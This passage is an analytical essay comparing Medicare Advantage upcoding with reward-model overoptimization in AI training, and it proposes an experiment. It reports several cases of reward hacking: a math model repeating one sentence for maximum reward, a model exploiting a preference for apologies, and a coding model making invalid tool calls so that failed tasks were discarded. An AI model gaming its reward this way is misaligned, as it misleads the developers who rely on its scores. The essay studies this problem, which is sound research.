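| Training steps | One step = one year | 1.5 | 9,000 |
| Revisions of the rule | One run = ten years | 0.0025 | 15 |
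| Payment cycles | One run = one year | 0.00025 | 1.5 |
| Calendar time | One run = two days | 0.0000014 | 0.008 |

The highest answer is about a million times the lowest. Even without the row that gives an absurd 9,000 points of inflation, the answers differ by a factor of about 1,800.

The same problem arises for a model that keeps learning while people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that the maker of the coding tool Cursor retrains on users' reactions. The company can release a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. At that pace, a rate of 1.5 points per calendar year would add less than a thousandth of a point per version, while a rate of 1.5 points per version would add more than 2,600 points a year.

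Training steps are a poor unit of time even for comparing AI systems with each other. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50 to 33 percent correct on an 84-question test between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, the release page of an open language model, reports that 1,850 extra steps improved the model's instruction following and left its reasoning about as good as before. That run used rewards that a program can verify, which are probably harder to game than a learned score.

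The choice of reward matters even when the method and number of steps stay the same. In *MEND* (2026), training an image generator for 200 updates against a model of human preferences also raised its scores on other evaluators. Another 200-update run, against a model of aesthetic ratings, raised the aesthetic score from 5.2 to 9.7, but the scores on every other evaluator collapsed.

KL divergence seems more promising because it measures how far behavior has moved, however long that took. It can even describe coding. For the surge in one heart failure code, from 2.7 to 20.6 percent of heart failure patients, the KL divergence is:

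0.206 × log(0.206 / 0.027) + 0.794 × log(0.794 / 0.973) ≈ 0.26

That figure is for one code and one patient. For 1,000 patients whom the hospitals coded independently, it would be about 260. The figure would be the same even if the code paid nothing, so it can't show how much the change inflated payments.

The AI figures are no more consistent. The legal model lost a third of its accuracy by a logged KL divergence of 0.007. In the first round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the average gold score became negative only beyond a KL divergence of about 200, nearly 28,000 times as much. Part of the difference may come from the units, since training software often logs KL per token (a word or part of a word) instead of per answer. If the legal model's figure is per token and its answers averaged 300 tokens, the gap would still be about 90-fold. Either way, no single conversion of the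 Medicare rate can be right for both systems.

### Comparisons that need no clock

Some quantities, such as the real share of a measured gain, don't involve time. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured something close to this share for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model on competition math problems, using one of these models as the reward. Its average reward on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, but fell to 0.472 when they reworded its solutions without changing the math. Style therefore accounted for 43 percent of the gain, and the other 57 percent remained after rewording.

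This test has the same weakness as recoding old hospital charts. Rewording a solution can't fix wrong math, just as recoding a chart can't correct what the doctor wrote. The trained model never solved more than about 4 percent of its training problems, so almost none of the 57 percent that survived rewording came from better math.

The table compares the two fields. The Medicare figures come from different programs and periods.

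| | Medicare | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real share after neutral recoding or rewording | 67%, then 50% (hospitals, 1986–88) | At most 57% (math solutions) |
| Real share judged by an outside measure | Near zero (patients of doctors who joined corporate practices) | Near zero (math accuracy) |
| Inflation due to a few features | 29 codes made up 52% of the coding gap in ten conditions | No comparable figure |
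| Part of a correction later lost | All of it in about two years (2014 model) | No comparable figure |

The similarity in the first two rows is weak evidence of a common pattern. The hospital figure changed by 17 points in one year, and the AI figure comes from one small model and one reward model. The real share also depends on how far optimization has gone. In the *MEND* run against human preferences, the last 150 of the 200 updates produced 20 percent of the rise in the trained score but 4 percent of the rise in the score from one of the other evaluators.

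AI training can also produce inflation that depends on very few features. When Tiwari and colleagues used a second process reward model, the language model soon gave the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error and earned the maximum reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favor apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. These cases are more extreme than anything in the Medicare data, but they may have attracted attention because they are extreme. A fair comparison would need the share of inflation due to each feature across many ordinary training runs.

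The experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closest to measuring how well a correction lasts. They refitted the reward model over four rounds, each time adding judgments on the latest model's answers. Overoptimization shrank each round, with most of the improvement in the first three, and a little remained after the fourth. The most reliable version pooled all the judgments and restarted training from the original model in every round.

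CMS can't restart insurers in this way, because they keep the software and staff they acquired under the old formula. Wolf and colleagues also tested a closer parallel, in which they continued training the latest model instead of restarting. After the model had overoptimized in the first two rounds, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Refitting can therefore fail when the system being scored retains what it learned under the old scoring rule, but the experiment doesn't show how much of a successful correction would later be lost.

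### Which way the differences bias a forecast

Several differences between insurers and AI training suggest that a Medicare-based forecast would predict too little erosion. One is that an insurer that invents diagnoses risks repayment and a fraud case, while a model in training risks only a lower reward. The size of this bias is unclear, because Chang and colleagues note that penalties for upcoding are too rare to show what they cost an insurer. Developers can also add penalties. Cursor's model learned to make invalid requests to its software tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded examples with invalid requests from training. Jackson and colleagues ended this by counting those requests as failures.

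Labor costs bias the forecast in the same direction. Reviewing a chart takes staff time, though AI tools may be making it cheaper, while an AI model can try thousands of answers for only the cost of computing. In the best-response model, cutting the cost to a hundredth would multiply inflation by 100 unless something else limited it.

In Medicare, the number of plausible diagnoses is such a limit. Each condition category counts only once per member, and a severe form of a disease is most plausible in someone who already has a milder one. In the heaviest upcoding scenario that Kaur and colleagues simulated, the average number of categories per person rose only 18 percent, from 1.52 to 1.79. A written answer has more room for padding. The legal model's answers grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and legal jargon, while the share of correct answers fell by 43 percentage points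 over the full run. Some reward models have a maximum score, which limits the measured inflation but not the loss of quality.

AI training also optimizes the score more directly. An insurer has to work through managers, contractors and doctors, who have their own aims, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself toward higher-scoring answers.

Competition among insurers can bias a Medicare-based forecast for AI in either direction. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Improving Medicare Advantage by Accounting for Large Differences in Upcoding Across Plans* explains that insurers that code more can attract members with better benefits, gaining both market share and profit per member. A single model in training is not under this competitive pressure. But a coding practice may take years to spread between insurers, while a model that learns a trick can use it in all its answers at once. The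 forecast could therefore be too slow early in training and too fast later.

A KL penalty makes a Medicare forecast too pessimistic, provided the penalty is strong enough. With R for the reward model's score, the reward used in training becomes:

R − β log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

The average penalty is β times the KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues set β at 0.0001, so even at a KL divergence of 200 the penalty averaged only 0.02 points.

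Revising the scoring rule more often than CMS, which takes years to revise its risk score, should also slow erosion. Cursor's five-hour cycle, however, updates the model that earns the reward, and that model corresponds to the insurer. Cursor revises the scoring rule separately, when it finds a problem. For example, it changed the reward after the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Updating the model more often without also revising the rule more often would speed up erosion.

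Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users, because they notice when a model fails to do what they want. In a comparison of versions, users kept 2.28 percent more of the retrained model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These results are encouraging, but they are a weak check on the reward because they measure something close to the user reactions that supply it.

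How fast each side adapts can also change where the process settles. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), a rule-maker that gives people time to adapt can choose its rule in anticipation of their response, while one that updates faster than they do reacts to them. In one setting the paper studies, both sides prefer that the rule-maker react. A developer who refits every day may therefore settle on a different kind of rule than CMS would, even after many rounds.

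### The case for the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that the same mathematics can describe both systems. In the best-response model, an insurer that changes the reported features by a gains θᵀa and pays ½aᵀHa. Suppose a reward model is also linear, with weights θ, and the features of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. If training shifts the average features by a and leaves their spread unchanged, the KL divergence is ½aᵀΣ⁻¹a. With a KL penalty, training then maximizes:

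θᵀa − ½ aᵀ(βΣ⁻¹)a

This is the same as the insurer's problem, with H = βΣ⁻¹. Features that varied widely in the original answers are easy to change, and a higher β makes every feature harder to change. In both problems, halving all the weights cuts score inflation to a quarter.

Nobody has measured the insurers' H, but a developer chooses β and can estimate Σ, so AI training could test the response model with a known H. That isn't possible with the Medicare data. The response model matches AI training exactly only when the reward is linear and the AI model has finished adapting. The match is likely to be worst for unfamiliar answers, where reward models make many of their errors.

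Wang and Huang make a broader argument based on an economic theory of jobs with several tasks, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer can't measure. They assume that a model divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the reward covers. For each kind they define a distortion index:

covered by the reward: D = λ(r / w) + (1 − λ)

not covered: D = 1 − λ

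Here w is how much the developer values a quality, r is the weight the reward gives it, and λ is how far the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, determines the model's behavior. Suppose λ is 0.5 and w is 1 for every quality. A quality with a reward weight of 2 has an index of 1.5, and one that the reward doesn't cover has an index of 0.5. If all qualities are equally easy to produce, the model puts more effort into those with a higher index.

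Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation, much as researchers compare private plans with fee-for-service Medicare. Their theory predicts which qualities a model will neglect, but it has no unit of time, so it doesn't support applying the speed of erosion estimated from Medicare to AI.

They also expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair matters, 10 tools require at least 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 100 tools require at least 5,050. Checking only the individual tools would cover at most 18 percent of these with 10 tools and 2 percent with 100. The number of condition categories in the risk score does not grow this way, because CMS sets it.

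### The case against it

The strongest objection is that insurers mostly change the description of a patient, while training changes the answer. An extra diagnosis code doesn't make a patient sicker or healthier, so coding alone can reduce the real share of a rise in scores to zero but not below it. The real share for hospitals was negative in 2008 because surgery fell, not because of the codes. But training a model to score higher can make its answers worse, as happened in the legal experiment. Medicare has no measured equivalent of that decline, so its data can't show when the decline would begin.

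Average inflation, which researchers have measured best in Medicare, is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. The same constant would cost Medicare billions of dollars. However, a general fall in suspicion scores would let more misconduct past a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score.

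The closest Medicare evidence on ranking errors is the variation in coding among insurers. That variation is measured at one point in time, and its growth rate has not been established.

Even the direction in which true quality changes can vary in AI. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Neither an imperfect reward alone nor a growth rate from Medicare determines which of these will happen.

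These objections rule out using the Medicare rate as a forecast for AI. They apply less strongly to the Medicare studies' methods, such as scoring the same cases under the old and new rules or checking a gain against an outcome that the score didn't affect.

### An experiment that would settle more

In a better test, researchers would optimize a model against a reward model, refit the reward model and repeat. They would also keep a reference set of questions, answers and judgments that they never use to train either model. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is a good template. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained a language model with 410 million, and repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

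The new experiment could run for eight rounds of 2,000 steps in four versions.

| Reward model | Model being trained | Closest Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Never refitted | Continues from the last round | Risk score between revisions |
| Refitted on the original model's answers | Continues from the last round | Risk score fitted on fee-for-service claims |
| Refitted on the latest model's answers | Continues from the last round | Yearly refit of hospital weights |
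| Refitted on the latest model's answers | Starts again each round | None |

With eight seeds, this would take 512,000 training steps, about 2.7 times as many as one four-round setup in the earlier experiment. Every refit should use the same number of judgments, because a reward model improves with more data even if nothing else changes.

At regular intervals, the researchers should log the number of steps, the elapsed time, the average proxy and gold scores, and the KL divergence per answer from both the original model and the model at the start of the round. They should also log how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order, both on the protected set and on the latest model's answers, since a reward model can stay accurate on old answers while failing on new ones. To measure concentration, they could rewrite samples of answers to remove one feature at a time, such as apologies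 or extra length, and record how much the proxy score falls.

Using the protected set to decide when to stop training would make it another target, so the researchers should split it in two and leave one half unopened until every run has ended.

Repeating some runs with different step sizes and KL penalties would test the clocks. If accuracy fell along the same curve in every run when plotted against KL divergence, but not when plotted against steps, KL would be the better clock for that kind of training. If the curves differed on every clock, there would be no common speed of accuracy loss even among closely related AI systems.

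Two results would count against the Medicare pattern. The first is a gold score that keeps falling while the proxy score rises, because heavier coding doesn't make patients' health worse. The second is an increase, to at least double between the first refit and the last, in the number of steps that erase half of a refit's gain in ranking accuracy. Under the Medicare pattern, that number should stay about the same, since coding growth used up the gain from the 2014 model at roughly its usual pace. If it did at least double, Medicare would be too pessimistic a guide to repeated refitting.

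Existing results are already some evidence against the pattern on both points. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold score fell below zero in the first round, and overoptimization shrank with later refits when training restarted from the original model. But the versions that continued training from the latest model are a better test, because insurers carry their methods over from one formula to the next.
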